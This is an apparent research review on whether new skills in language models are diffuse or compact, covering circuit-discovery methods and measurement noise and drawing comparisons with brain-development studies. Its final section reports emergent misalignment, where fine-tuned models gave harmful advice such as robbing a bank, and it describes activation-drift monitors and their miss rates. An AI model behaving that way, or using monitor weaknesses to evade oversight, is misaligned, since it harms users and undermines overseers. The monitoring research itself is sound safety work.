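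None of these ablations compared checkpoints of one model, so they provide no evidence that a skill spreads during training. Tigges and colleagues examined both model size and training time, and found that larger models had larger circuits but that circuit size showed no clear trend during training. A skill in a frontier model may be hard to localize because the model is huge, whether the skill is new or old.

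### Backup copies and self-repair

Backup copies can make a mastered skill hard to localize by ablation, as with the induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied and the copying heads that Dong studied in fully trained Pythia models.

Chen and colleagues describe a way to detect such redundancy. Disabling one of two interchangeable heads changes nothing, but corrupting both and then restoring one brings the skill back. When a skill needs both heads, restoring only one has no effect. A search that uses both disabling and restoring can find both arrangements.

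Redundancy concerns what spare components can do in an intact model, while self-repair is a change in other components after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer during factual recall caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and would give a model an obvious reason to develop backups.

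Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this compensation comes from components that constantly oppose the main ones, and whose opposition fades when the main signal disappears, rather than from backup components switching on. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score of the right answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, for a net effect of 3. If a researcher removes the head's signal, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 3 even though the head was contributing 5.

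They tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Instead of deleting the main signal outright, they varied its strength λ from +1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured the contribution E of each later unit. If a spare part switched on only after a failure, E would stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues found an approximately straight line:

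E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the main signal, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. Of the 81 later units Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, meaning their γ was negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. The units were chosen for their links to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for a model's components in general.

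Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is, but does not necessarily hide it. In the same four models, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. The tests included only statement pairs that the models judged correctly, and this mastered skill was still compact enough to find. Ahmad and colleagues studied finished models, so they could not show whether counterweights strengthen as a skill matures.

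## Is the diffuseness in the network or in the measurement?

A weak skill could look diffuse even if only a few components produced it. Localization scores compare a component's effect with the model's overall performance on the task, and when that performance is barely above the baseline, the measurement error can be as large as the effect. Better tools could show whether most reports of diffuse early skills come from such errors or whether the skills really are spread out. Measurement error is a more plausible explanation for weak skills than for newly learned ones, but it is hard to test because researchers usually leave weak skills out of their studies.

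### How a small effect magnifies errors

Faithfulness (F) is a ratio with the model's full effect as its denominator. If a researcher's measurement of the circuit's effect is off by 0.1, then

error in F = 0.1 / (m(M) − m(∅))

The error in F is about 3 percentage points when the full effect m(M) − m(∅) is 3.4, but 50 points when the full effect is 0.2. A circuit that truly preserves 80% of the performance could score from 77% to 83% in the first case and from 30% to 130% in the second.

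Errors of this kind can make a circuit look too small as easily as too large. The bias towards diffuseness comes from an earlier step, in which the researcher ranks the components by their estimated effects and adds them, largest first, until the circuit performs well enough. Suppose ten of a network's 10,000 components carry a skill in equal shares, the rest contribute nothing, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02.

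- If the skill's full effect is 3.4, each of the ten has a true effect of 0.34, or 17 standard deviations. They take the top ten places, and any five of them recover half of the skill.
- If the full effect is 0.2, each of the ten has a true effect of 0.02, or one standard deviation. About 16% of the irrelevant components score higher than that by chance, so roughly 1,585 of them rank above the middle of the ten. The researcher must now take about 1,590 components to collect five that matter.

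The circuit is equally compact in both cases, but its measured size has grown by a factor of more than 300.

The example assumes that random error stays constant as the skill weakens, which may not be true. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. With fast gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. If this variation shrank in proportion to the effect, ranking would be no harder for weak skills than for strong ones. In the fine-tuning experiments on Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, rankings were unstable for initially weak skills, which suggests that the variation doesn't shrink proportionally, though the weak and strong skills were also different tasks.

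Noise is a serious problem even for strong skills. Méloux and colleagues found circuits from resampled data across three models and three standard tasks, and the average overlap between circuits was only 0.56. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Some of this noise comes from the scoring method and can be reduced. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a score that produced circuits at least as stable as those from the usual gradient method, and similarly faithful. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that filtering out components with unstable contributions was particularly effective in a competition between localization methods.

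A weak skill's low signal cannot explain the best evidence that new skills are diffuse. When Yao and colleagues counted hundreds of neurons behind subject-verb agreement at step 2,000, the agreement gap was already about as large as at the end of training, so an error of 0.1 matters about equally at both points. The early rankings could still be worse for other reasons, such as gradients being a poorer guide in a partly trained network.

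### Why so few studies include weak skills

Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from poorly performing early checkpoints are generally not meaningful, which reflects the common practice of studying circuits only where the model performs well. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, state more broadly that circuit study is "only meaningful for behaviors the model reliably exhibits". They kept only model-task combinations with reasonable accuracy, and GPT-2 small appears in the results for just two of their four tasks.

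Even when researchers study weak skills, the results can be hard to interpret. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how five Pythia models copy repeated sequences. They left the smallest model out of one estimate because its accuracy of 30–67% made the figure unstable. Li and Subramani found necessity hard to interpret in OLMo-2-1B because the model's accuracy was near chance for most of training. Researchers have seldom published any circuit for a weak skill, so we can learn little about these skills from the shortage of compact circuits.

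Dropping the items a weak model gets wrong doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model picks the right one of two verb forms 55% of the time because it knows the answer for 10% of the sentences and guesses on the rest. Lucky guesses then account for 45 of every 55 correct answers, or 82% of the items kept. At 97% accuracy, they would account for only 3%. A circuit found from the weaker model's remaining items would mostly reflect whatever determines its guesses.

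### Circuits that reproduce right answers but not wrong ones

If circuits describe only how a model succeeds, they will miss much of what a model does when it has barely learned a task. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring separately how often a circuit reproduces a model's right answers and how often it reproduces its exact wrong answers. On name completion, GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on about 0.9% of prompts. With everything outside the circuit set to its average value, four circuits reproduced 97.3–99.5% of the right answers but only 11.4–41.7% of the errors. One of the four, the best-known circuit for the task, which researchers had assembled by hand, had a faithfulness of 0.96 but reproduced 15% of the errors.

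Part of this gap may be an artifact of the measurement. Models tend to make errors when two answers are almost tied, and even a small disturbance can then change the outcome. Ablating most of the network might therefore make a circuit fail on errors just because they are close calls. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured the margin between the model's top two answers on each prompt, paired each error with a right answer whose margin was within about 0.1, and compared the circuit's performance on the two groups.

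| Circuit | Right answers reproduced, all | Right answers reproduced, matched | Errors reproduced, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, by hand | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| Name completion, gradient method | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Python documentation, by hand | 77.1% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| Python documentation, gradient method | 65.6% | 56.7% | 69.4% |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B, 2% of connections | 80.0% | 46.7% | 54.9% |

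For the hard science questions, the gap disappears once the right answers are equally uncertain. For name completion, it shrinks but remains in all twelve combinations of circuit and ablation method. It also remains in most of the Python tests, where the model predicts the next argument name in a function's documentation, and in some tests on easier science questions. In Gemma-2 2B, for instance, gaps of 15–21 points remain with 5%, 10% and 20% of the connections.

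Low margins therefore do cause measurement problems, especially for a weak skill, which has low margins on most prompts. But they don't explain the whole gap, and the rest must come from the network. Zhang and colleagues found part of it by extending the hand-built circuit for name completion, which consists of 26 attention heads, each active at particular token positions. They searched for additions that would reproduce the missing errors and settled on 63 more combinations of head and position. On new prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced 17–41% of the errors.

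Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. In "Courtney gave a bone to", the word "bone" affects the heads that normally steer the model away from the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues gave the restored heads information from a sentence about a "snack" instead, and the circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts where it had newly reproduced the model's errors. GPT-2 small's mistakes thus depend on many components that its successes hardly need. If the same is true of half-learned skills, some of their diffuseness is in the network. But these are the rare mistakes of a model that has mastered the task, and a model that has barely learned it may fail for other reasons.

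### Different circuits can pass the same test

Counting components also assumes there is one circuit to count. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes names, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each chose the right name every time when all other connections were set to zero. The two circuits shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

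This doesn't show that the intact model contains two independent copies of the skill. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the first circuit and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46%, although more than 1,190 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. The second circuit seems to work only when the rest of the network is switched off, so the search may have assembled a new solution from the network's parts rather than finding one the model uses. Either way, the size of a circuit that passes the test is not the number of components the model relies on.

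Repeated searches can produce different circuits even when they aren't designed to. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched three times, each time with a fresh sample of tokens from the same frequency range. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.39. But each circuit worked about as well on the other samples as on its own, so such a low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the mechanisms are different.

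The standard score also doesn't reliably identify the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four search methods. In 13.2–24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. Ablation changes the inputs that the remaining components receive, and some circuits happen to work better with the altered inputs. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 persistent cases.

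A skill can also look diffuse because the test set mixes examples that rely on different compact mechanisms. Rai and colleagues combined arithmetic with a task about which object is in which box. The two tasks use different circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, but a search on the mixture returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the first and 0.70 on the second. Variants of one task can also use different circuits. The circuit for each variant worked on the other in only 43 of 136 pairs. A half-learned skill might consist of several partial methods that each work on some sentences. Averaging over the sentences would then produce a large circuit, even if the model used few components for each sentence.

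### The answer changes with the unit

In the finished models that Li and Subramani tested, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit recurred across most examples of the task when the units were attention heads and MLP layers. When the units were single neurons, the median was 3.9%. A researcher would therefore conclude that a model uses mostly the same components across examples or mostly different ones, depending on the unit chosen.

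Even the choice of what to call a "neuron" can greatly change the size of a circuit. An MLP layer computes thousands of activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output vector. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits made of activations with circuits made of single entries in the output vector. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method shrank them further, to about 200 neurons with almost perfect faithfulness. The 100-fold difference is larger than the 18-fold drop in agreement neurons during the training of Pythia-1B.

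Yao and colleagues used the same unit and method at all checkpoints, so neither can explain that drop. But how to interpret the drop depends on the unit, because at step 2,000 the skill was hard to localize to neurons but not to attention heads. Counting directions at that checkpoint would help settle the interpretation. Comparing counts from different studies is even riskier. In Li and Subramani's tests, two attribution methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks produced circuits with an overlap of 0.56.

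### Young or old, weak or strong

Age and strength give four combinations, and the evidence is very uneven:

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Young** | Agreement soon after Pythia learns it: hundreds of neurons, few heads. Induction: a few strongly selective heads. | Early checkpoints and tasks at the start of fine-tuning: unstable rankings and no reliable count. |
| **Old** | Most published circuits: usually compact, though seldom unique. | Rare facts and tokens, hard questions, low-resource languages: some signs of extra components, but few direct tests. |

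Old but weak skills, such as recalling rare facts, can show whether weakness alone makes a skill diffuse. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) that a model's ability to answer a factual question depends on how many training documents concern that fact, so facts with few documents stay weak in finished models. But the weakness may lie in retrieval. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models store facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages almost as often as facts from popular ones, but have much more trouble recalling them. A fact could therefore have a compact representation that ordinary questions often fail to reach. That would fit the earlier finding that circuits identified with rare facts also worked on common ones.

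Rare tokens offer better evidence that the diffuseness is in the network. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, found that in GPT-2 XL and Pythia models, predicting rare tokens requires neurons beyond those that suffice for common ones. These extra neurons do not form clusters, and no attention heads specialize in sending information to them. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) also describes the neurons as scattered, but activating in a coordinated way. Scattered neurons can still have large individual effects, so this is evidence that rare tokens involve more components, but not necessarily that each component's effect is weak.

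Bayat Makou and colleagues show why such comparisons need caution. In the four larger Pythia models, copying rare tokens required slightly larger circuits than copying common ones (3.2% of all connections against 2.5% in Pythia-1.4B). But when they added the connections found only in one frequency range's circuit to a shared core, performance on the other ranges improved by 81–97% as much as on that range. The extra connections were generally useful and had little to do with rarity, so the larger circuits don't show that the rarer case is more diffuse. These four models were also at least 93% accurate on rare tokens, so the skill was not weak in them. In the smallest model, where it was weak, the circuits for rare tokens were slightly smaller than those for common ones.

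Two of Zhang and colleagues' tests also concern weak skills in finished models. The model that completes Python documentation is right about 65% of the time, and a circuit of 500 connections reproduced roughly two thirds of both its right answers and its errors. Gemma-2 2B answers about 60% of the hard science questions correctly, and a circuit with 1% of its connections reproduced 80% of its right answers and 54% of its wrong ones. So weak skills can sometimes be localized, at least in part. However, the science circuit may mostly contain general-purpose components, as circuits of heads and layers often did in Li and Subramani's tests.

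There is less evidence from languages. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows that two multilingual models use mostly the same heads and MLP layers for name completion in different languages, with language-specific signals passing through them. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) attributes part of a model's weakness in Arabic to tokenization. The tokenizer splits Arabic words into small fragments, which the first layers have to reassemble before doing anything else. This suggests that a skill can be weak because of its input even when its later circuit is shared and intact. No published work seems to compare circuit size between a language that a model performs well in and one that it performs badly in.

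### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest control is to compare checkpoints at which the model performs equally well. Yao and colleagues' data allow this, and some brain-imaging researchers match performance in the same way when they compare children with adults. This rules out low signal as the cause of a difference. It can't be used for a skill that is still weak, but the researcher can instead make the measurements equally unreliable. If the agreement gap is 0.2 early and 3.4 late, the late signal is 17 times stronger. Adding random error to the late scores until they are 17 times noisier would make the two checkpoints comparable. If the mastered skill then appeared to need as many components as the weak one, the measurement would explain the difference.

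Random circuits provide a noise floor. Li and Subramani ablated a random set with the same number and types of components as the circuit and counted only the additional damage:

Nec = (accuracy with the random set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones of the same size, and all 75 of their circuits outperformed every random one. Such a result is hard to get for a weak skill. If a model is 52% accurate on a two-way choice, removing the skill lowers its accuracy by two percentage points, but the standard error with 200 test items is 3.5 points. A study of weak skills therefore needs many more items, as well as repeated searches at the same checkpoint to measure how much the circuits vary from one search to the next.

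The most direct test would be to plant a circuit of known size and strength in a network. Geng and colleagues already use ten small networks with known computations, from the InterpBench benchmark, and found that even there the standard score is sometimes higher for the wrong circuit. To test the low-signal argument, a researcher could plant a circuit with five components, reduce its output in steps from full strength to a few percent, and run the same search each time. If the measured size grew as the output fell, the search would be producing the diffuseness. Planting a strong circuit with 500 components would also show whether the search can detect a diffuse skill. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a similar check on their own method. They trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their search detected the difference.

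Planted circuits may be tidier than those that form in training, so it would also help to train two models for the same length of time and vary only how well they learn one skill. Renduchintala and Bhatia's experiment with reflexive pronouns shows that this is feasible, since a small change to the training data greatly improved the skill. Nobody seems to have compared the circuits of two such models.

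## What brain development studies found about the same question

Soon after developmental neuroscientists began scanning children with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) in the 1990s, they asked whether a skill is spread over more tissue in a young brain than in a mature one. Many early studies suggested that it is, and that activity becomes more focal with age. That conclusion now looks less secure, partly because children differ from adults in performance, experience and how still they lie in the scanner, and any of these differences can change a brain scan.

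fMRI doesn't record neurons directly. It tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow their firing, usually as a difference between doing a task and resting. In this literature, "diffuse" means that many regions are more active during the task, whether or not the task depends on them. For networks, the word has a stricter, causal meaning.

### Regions that start out broadly tuned

Mark Johnson, a developmental neuroscientist, contrasts two accounts of how brain regions become specialized. In the maturational account, each region has its function from the start, and a skill appears when the region responsible for it matures. In his own account, interactive specialization, regions are biased towards certain kinds of information at birth but respond to many things. According to *Functional Brain Networks Develop from a “Local to Distributed” Organization* (2009), this implies that early in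 life a task partly activates large sets of regions, which then interact and compete until some of them respond selectively.

Researchers can use face recognition to distinguish Johnson's interactive specialization account from a maturational one. Both accounts would allow a region's response to faces to double between the ages of 5 and 15. According to *Pruning or tuning?* (2016), interactive specialization also predicts that the region will respond less to other objects as it becomes tuned to faces. The maturational account gives no reason to expect that decline.

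Johnson's account resembles what Wang and colleagues saw in a small transformer, where attention heads began with similar coefficients and then took on different functions. But a region can become more selective without the skill becoming concentrated in fewer regions. In OLMo-7B, more attention heads became active in factual recall while many of them took on narrower roles. A brain could likewise use more regions to process faces as each one becomes more selective.

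Evidence for the mechanism is also limited. According to interactive specialization, connections between brain regions drive the regions' specialization, so early connectivity should predict later selectivity. *Earlier connectivity and specialization predict longitudinal changes in phonological and semantic specialization* (2025) notes that very few studies have tested this, with mixed results. Two studies found that connectivity predicted specialization, but a study of numerical problem-solving found that connectivity and specialization changed independently.

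### The shift from diffuse to focal activity

Most of the evidence for a diffuse-to-focal shift comes from studies of executive function, the group of abilities that includes working memory, switching between rules and holding back a response. *Neural substrates of early executive function development* (Fiske and Holmboe, 2019) reviews this work. In one experiment, infants watched someone hide a toy repeatedly in one place and then in another, and had to look in the new place. The task increased the synchrony of electrical activity across the whole scalp at 5 months, but only at frontal and occipital sites at 10 months.

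Other studies used the go/no-go task, in which participants respond to most stimuli but must hold back when they see a particular one. Children aged 6 to 10 activated larger and more diffuse prefrontal regions than adults, whose activity rose mainly in the ventral prefrontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. However, comparing different people of different ages can confuse development with individual differences.

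Durston and colleagues reduced that problem in *A shift from diffuse to focal cortical activity with development* (2006) by scanning the same children at about 9 and again at about 11 while they performed an inhibitory control task. Activation increased in the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region associated with stopping a response, and decreased or stayed the same elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex.

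Scanning the same children twice provides better evidence than comparing children with adults, because stable differences between people can't explain a change within them. But Fiske and Holmboe describe the study as small, and two scans can't show what happened between them. Executive function also improves between ages 9 and 11, so a difference between the scans may reflect age, skill, or both. The infants in the toy experiment were also at an age when performance on that task improves.

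### Comparing children and adults who perform equally well

A child who finds a task hard may take longer, make more mistakes and concentrate harder than an adult. All of this can produce extra brain activity, so researchers who compare average children with average adults can't tell whether that activity comes from age or from difficulty.

Schlaggar and colleagues addressed this in 2002 by matching children and adults on performance. Science News' *Verbal Brains* reported that they scanned 21 adults aged 18 to 35 and 19 children aged 7 to 10 who answered single-word cues with single words. They wanted to separate the effects of the brain's physical maturation from those of the gap in verbal knowledge. They concluded that some differences in activity reflected the children's more limited experience with words and others reflected maturation.

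Matching participants on performance can help separate the effects of age and performance. Suppose adults average 95% on a task and children 80%. The researcher selects children and adults who all score around 90% and compares their brain activity. If a difference between the full groups disappears in the matched groups, performance is the likely explanation. If it remains, something else that varies with age must contribute. However, the matched groups are smaller, so the comparison is less sensitive and may miss a real difference. The children who remain may also be unusually advanced.

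Brown, Lugar and colleagues, in a later study from the same laboratory, *Developmental changes in human cerebral functional organization for word generation*, also identified regions where activity differed between school-age children and young adults despite equivalent performance. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Adult and child brains perform tasks differently* (2005), Schlaggar said that children who match adults on these tasks "do so with a different set of brain regions". Because a different set is not necessarily a larger one, this result fits the view that skills move as they mature at least as well as the view that they concentrate.

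Two people can also have the same accuracy while one finds the task much harder. Fiske and Holmboe mention one interpretation of the go/no-go results in which children recruit additional regions to reach adult-level performance. In that case, researchers who matched children and adults on accuracy alone would attribute the extra activity to age rather than to difficulty.

### Less activation is not necessarily more efficiency

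The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack has cautioned against reading changes in activation as signs of maturation or efficiency. A weaker signal could mean that fewer neurons fire, that the same neurons fire for less time, or that the person has switched to another strategy. Calling the brain "more efficient" doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

The signal can also change for reasons unrelated to the skill. *Complex Visual Search in Children and Adolescents* (2013) notes that changes in the coupling between neurons and blood vessels, and differences in data quality such as movement artefacts, could affect how localized activation appears at different ages. If younger children move more, their scans will be blurrier, and a compact area of activity may look diffuse. Matching the groups on performance wouldn't remove this problem.

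Measuring only average brain activity can miss the effects of learning, as an experiment with adults showed. Wiestler and Diedrichsen (2013), in *Skill learning strengthens cortical representations of motor sequences*, scanned people while they performed practised and unpractised finger sequences, then trained a classifier to identify each sequence from the fine-grained pattern of activity. The classifier identified practised sequences more reliably, especially from the supplementary motor area, although average activity had not increased.

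### How well the pattern has held up

Fiske and Holmboe conclude that development may be more nuanced than a simple shift from diffuse to focal activity. Many of the early fMRI studies compared about ten children or adolescents of widely varying ages with about ten adults, and Fiske and Holmboe call for larger replications that follow the same people over time. One study with an adequate sample of adolescents and adults found that activity increased with age in regions involved in stopping a response, including the right inferior frontal cortex. This agrees with the increase that Durston and colleagues saw, but does not support the decrease they saw in other regions.

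An earlier review, *Functional brain imaging across development* (Rubia, 2012), also emphasizes growth in activation. It reports that activation increases between childhood and adulthood in the frontal, striatal and parieto-temporal regions relevant to higher-level control, while it decreases in some earlier-developing regions at the back of the brain and in the limbic system. A count of active regions could therefore go up or down, depending on the task and which part of the brain researchers examine.

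Connectivity between regions, meaning how closely activity in two places rises and falls together, can suggest the opposite trend. In a study of inhibitory control that Fiske and Holmboe describe, children aged 4 to 6 had stronger short-range connectivity than adults within the right frontal and right parietal cortex, while adults had stronger long-range connectivity between the two areas. Individual regions may therefore become more focal while the network that links them becomes more distributed. As with agreement in Pythia, the answer depends on the unit of analysis.

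### Practice in adults

Adults can learn a new skill in weeks, after most of their physical development is over, so studying them helps separate the effects of learning from those of brain development. In *Repeated Structural Imaging Reveals Nonlinear Progression of Experience-Dependent Volume Changes*, Wenger, Kühn and colleagues (2017) had 15 right-handed people practise writing and drawing with their left hands for seven weeks, and scanned them up to 18 times. After four weeks, grey matter in the primary motor cortex had increased relative to a control group. Three weeks later, the difference was no longer reliable, although the participants had continued to practise and improve.

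Wenger and colleagues call this pattern expansion and renormalization. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Brain Auditions Different Cells*, Wenger compares it to a film audition in which the brain calls in many candidate cells, keeps the best and dismisses the rest. This idea is similar to Yao and colleagues' suggestion that a language model's early agreement circuit acts as a scaffold for a sparser one. But the scans measured tissue volume, so they could not show which cells took part in left-handed writing, or whether many cells carried the skill at first and few did later.

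*The learning-relative hemodynamic modulation of cortical plasticity* (2022) extends the idea to activation, which should rise early in learning and then return partly or fully to its starting level. Two studies with predictions registered in advance give this only limited support. In *A critical re-evaluation of fMRI signatures of motor sequence learning*, Berlot, Popp and Diedrichsen (2020) scanned people four times over five weeks of finger-sequence training. They found that activation in premotor and parietal areas decreased more for trained sequences than for untrained ones, and they found no increases related to learning.

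Garzón, Helms and colleagues (2023), in *Cortical changes during the learning of sequences of simultaneous finger presses*, tested a broader version of the theory with seven weekly sessions. Participants pressed chords with their left hands, as if playing a piano. They were randomly assigned to practise at home or to serve as controls, and 33 and 30 people respectively completed enough scans for the analysis. The theory made three predictions:

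| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Activity patterns vary a great deal between attempts at first, then become more consistent | No significant change |
| Overall activity starts high and falls with practice | Fell for trained sequences in parietal and premotor areas, but not in primary sensorimotor areas |
| Brain regions that control the movement grow, then partly shrink back | No significant change |

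Even the fall in activity is somewhat uncertain. The predicted difference between the practice group and the controls was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, perhaps because the controls also encountered the trained sequences at every weekly test. Still, faster movement can't explain the result, because everyone in the scanner had to follow the same beat, one chord every 0.7 seconds, both before and after training.

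### Designs that carry over to networks

Language model researchers could adapt the comparison of trained and untrained sequences in these experiments as a useful control. A researcher could choose two comparable skills that a finished model lacks, train it on one, and search for the circuits of both at every checkpoint. Changes in both would come from general drift in the model or from the search method, so changes limited to the trained skill would be better evidence that learning itself makes a circuit spread or concentrate. As in Ou and colleagues' experiments, starting from a finished model would also help to separate the effects of a skill being new from those of a model being early in its training.

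Wenger's argument against studies with only two scans also applies to comparing only two checkpoints. In the Pythia-410M run that lost much of its agreement skill and then relearned it, the first and last neuron counts alone would suggest a modest, steady decline.

Matching performance is easier in networks than in people, because a researcher can compare checkpoints of one model instead of selecting unusual children. But the comparison should cover more than accuracy, since two checkpoints can choose the right verb equally often but by different margins. Noisy estimates can also make a weak skill look diffuse, a problem similar to movement in the scanner.

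We can't learn from brain studies whether new skills in neural networks are diffuse. Children's brains change physically as they learn, by pruning synapses and insulating nerve fibres, while a Pythia model keeps the same number of heads and neurons throughout training. An active brain region may also be unnecessary for the task, just as a probe can find information that a network never uses. Experiments equivalent to ablation are rare in brain research and mostly limited to animals. Fiske and Holmboe cite one case, in which adult monkeys without a dorsolateral prefrontal cortex failed the hidden-toy task, as infant monkeys do. This shows that the region matters for the mature skill, but not how many regions a young animal needs when it first succeeds. In a language model, researchers can test that by ablating components at the checkpoint where the skill first appears.

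## Tracking misalignment inside a model while it forms

A monitor that watches a model during training may not need to find a circuit. It needs a reliable sign that a behaviour is developing, and a direction in activation space can provide one even when many components write to it. Because every attention head and MLP layer adds to the same vector h, the reading along a direction φ is a sum:

φ · h = φ · c₁ + φ · c₂ + … + φ · c_n

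where c_i is what component i adds. Suppose training makes each of 500 components add 0.0064 along φ, and any reading has a standard error of 0.05. As in the diffuse network B, the change in a single component is too small to detect, but the change in the sum is 3.2, which is 64 times the standard error. A mechanism too diffuse for a circuit search can therefore leave a clear signal.

This works only if the small contributions push in the same direction and the researcher knows φ. Even then, the researcher learns that something is changing but not which parts of the network produce the change.

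### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied test case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

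Researchers usually have a second language model grade the answers. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that score below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared a direction in a model's activations with the components that write to it. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. For each fine-tuned model, they computed a direction from the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then patched its attention heads into the original model, one at a time, to see which moved the activations along that direction. They also replaced the five heads with the largest effect in each fine-tuned model with the original model's versions.

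| Fine-tuned on | Part of the shift along the direction that the five heads reproduce | Misaligned answers | Misaligned answers after replacing the five heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 22% | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 48% | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Sports | 52% | 41.7% | 11.1% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three models, so part of the mechanism is compact. But about half or more of the shift came from elsewhere, possibly including the MLP layers, which Haseeb and Tahir didn't search. A monitor that reads the direction captures the whole shift. The misalignment rates are rough, since they come from only nine prompts.

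### Seven trait directions

Haseeb and Tahir needed misaligned models to find their directions. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, took theirs from the model before any harmful training. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The method has three steps:

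1. For each trait, they gave the original model five sets of instructions that embody the trait and five that contradict it, each with the same 30 questions. The trait's direction is d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activations under the two kinds of instruction.
2. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations just before it would begin to answer. The drift along a trait at checkpoint k is (h_k − h_0) · d, where h_k is this average and h_0 is its value before fine-tuning.
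3. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, converted the seven drift values into a predicted misalignment rate. The monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues did this for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They fitted a separate random forest to each model as a monitor, using runs on four datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice. They then tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three other datasets. In 217 of these checkpoints, the measured misalignment rate was above 6%, which they count as dangerous. The monitors missed four of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

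Monitors built on other signals did worse:

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along a single "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Position on the main axis of the drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features from a small sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |
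| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of directions matters. With seven directions for unrelated traits, such as formality and humour, the same kind of monitor missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and with seven random directions it missed 43.9%. The autoencoder comparison is less informative, because the autoencoder had only 256 features and Nghiem and colleagues trained it on a small sample.

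A single axis, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variance in the drift. But a model's position on that axis was not enough to tell how misaligned it was, since two Llama runs ended at almost the same point with misalignment rates of 4.0% and 29.2%. The monitors could distinguish such cases because the runs drifted differently along the individual traits.

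### Alarms at the threshold

Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous. The monitor fired before the measured misalignment rate crossed 6% in four of those 24, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero steps and the longest was 20. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so some may have been early warnings.

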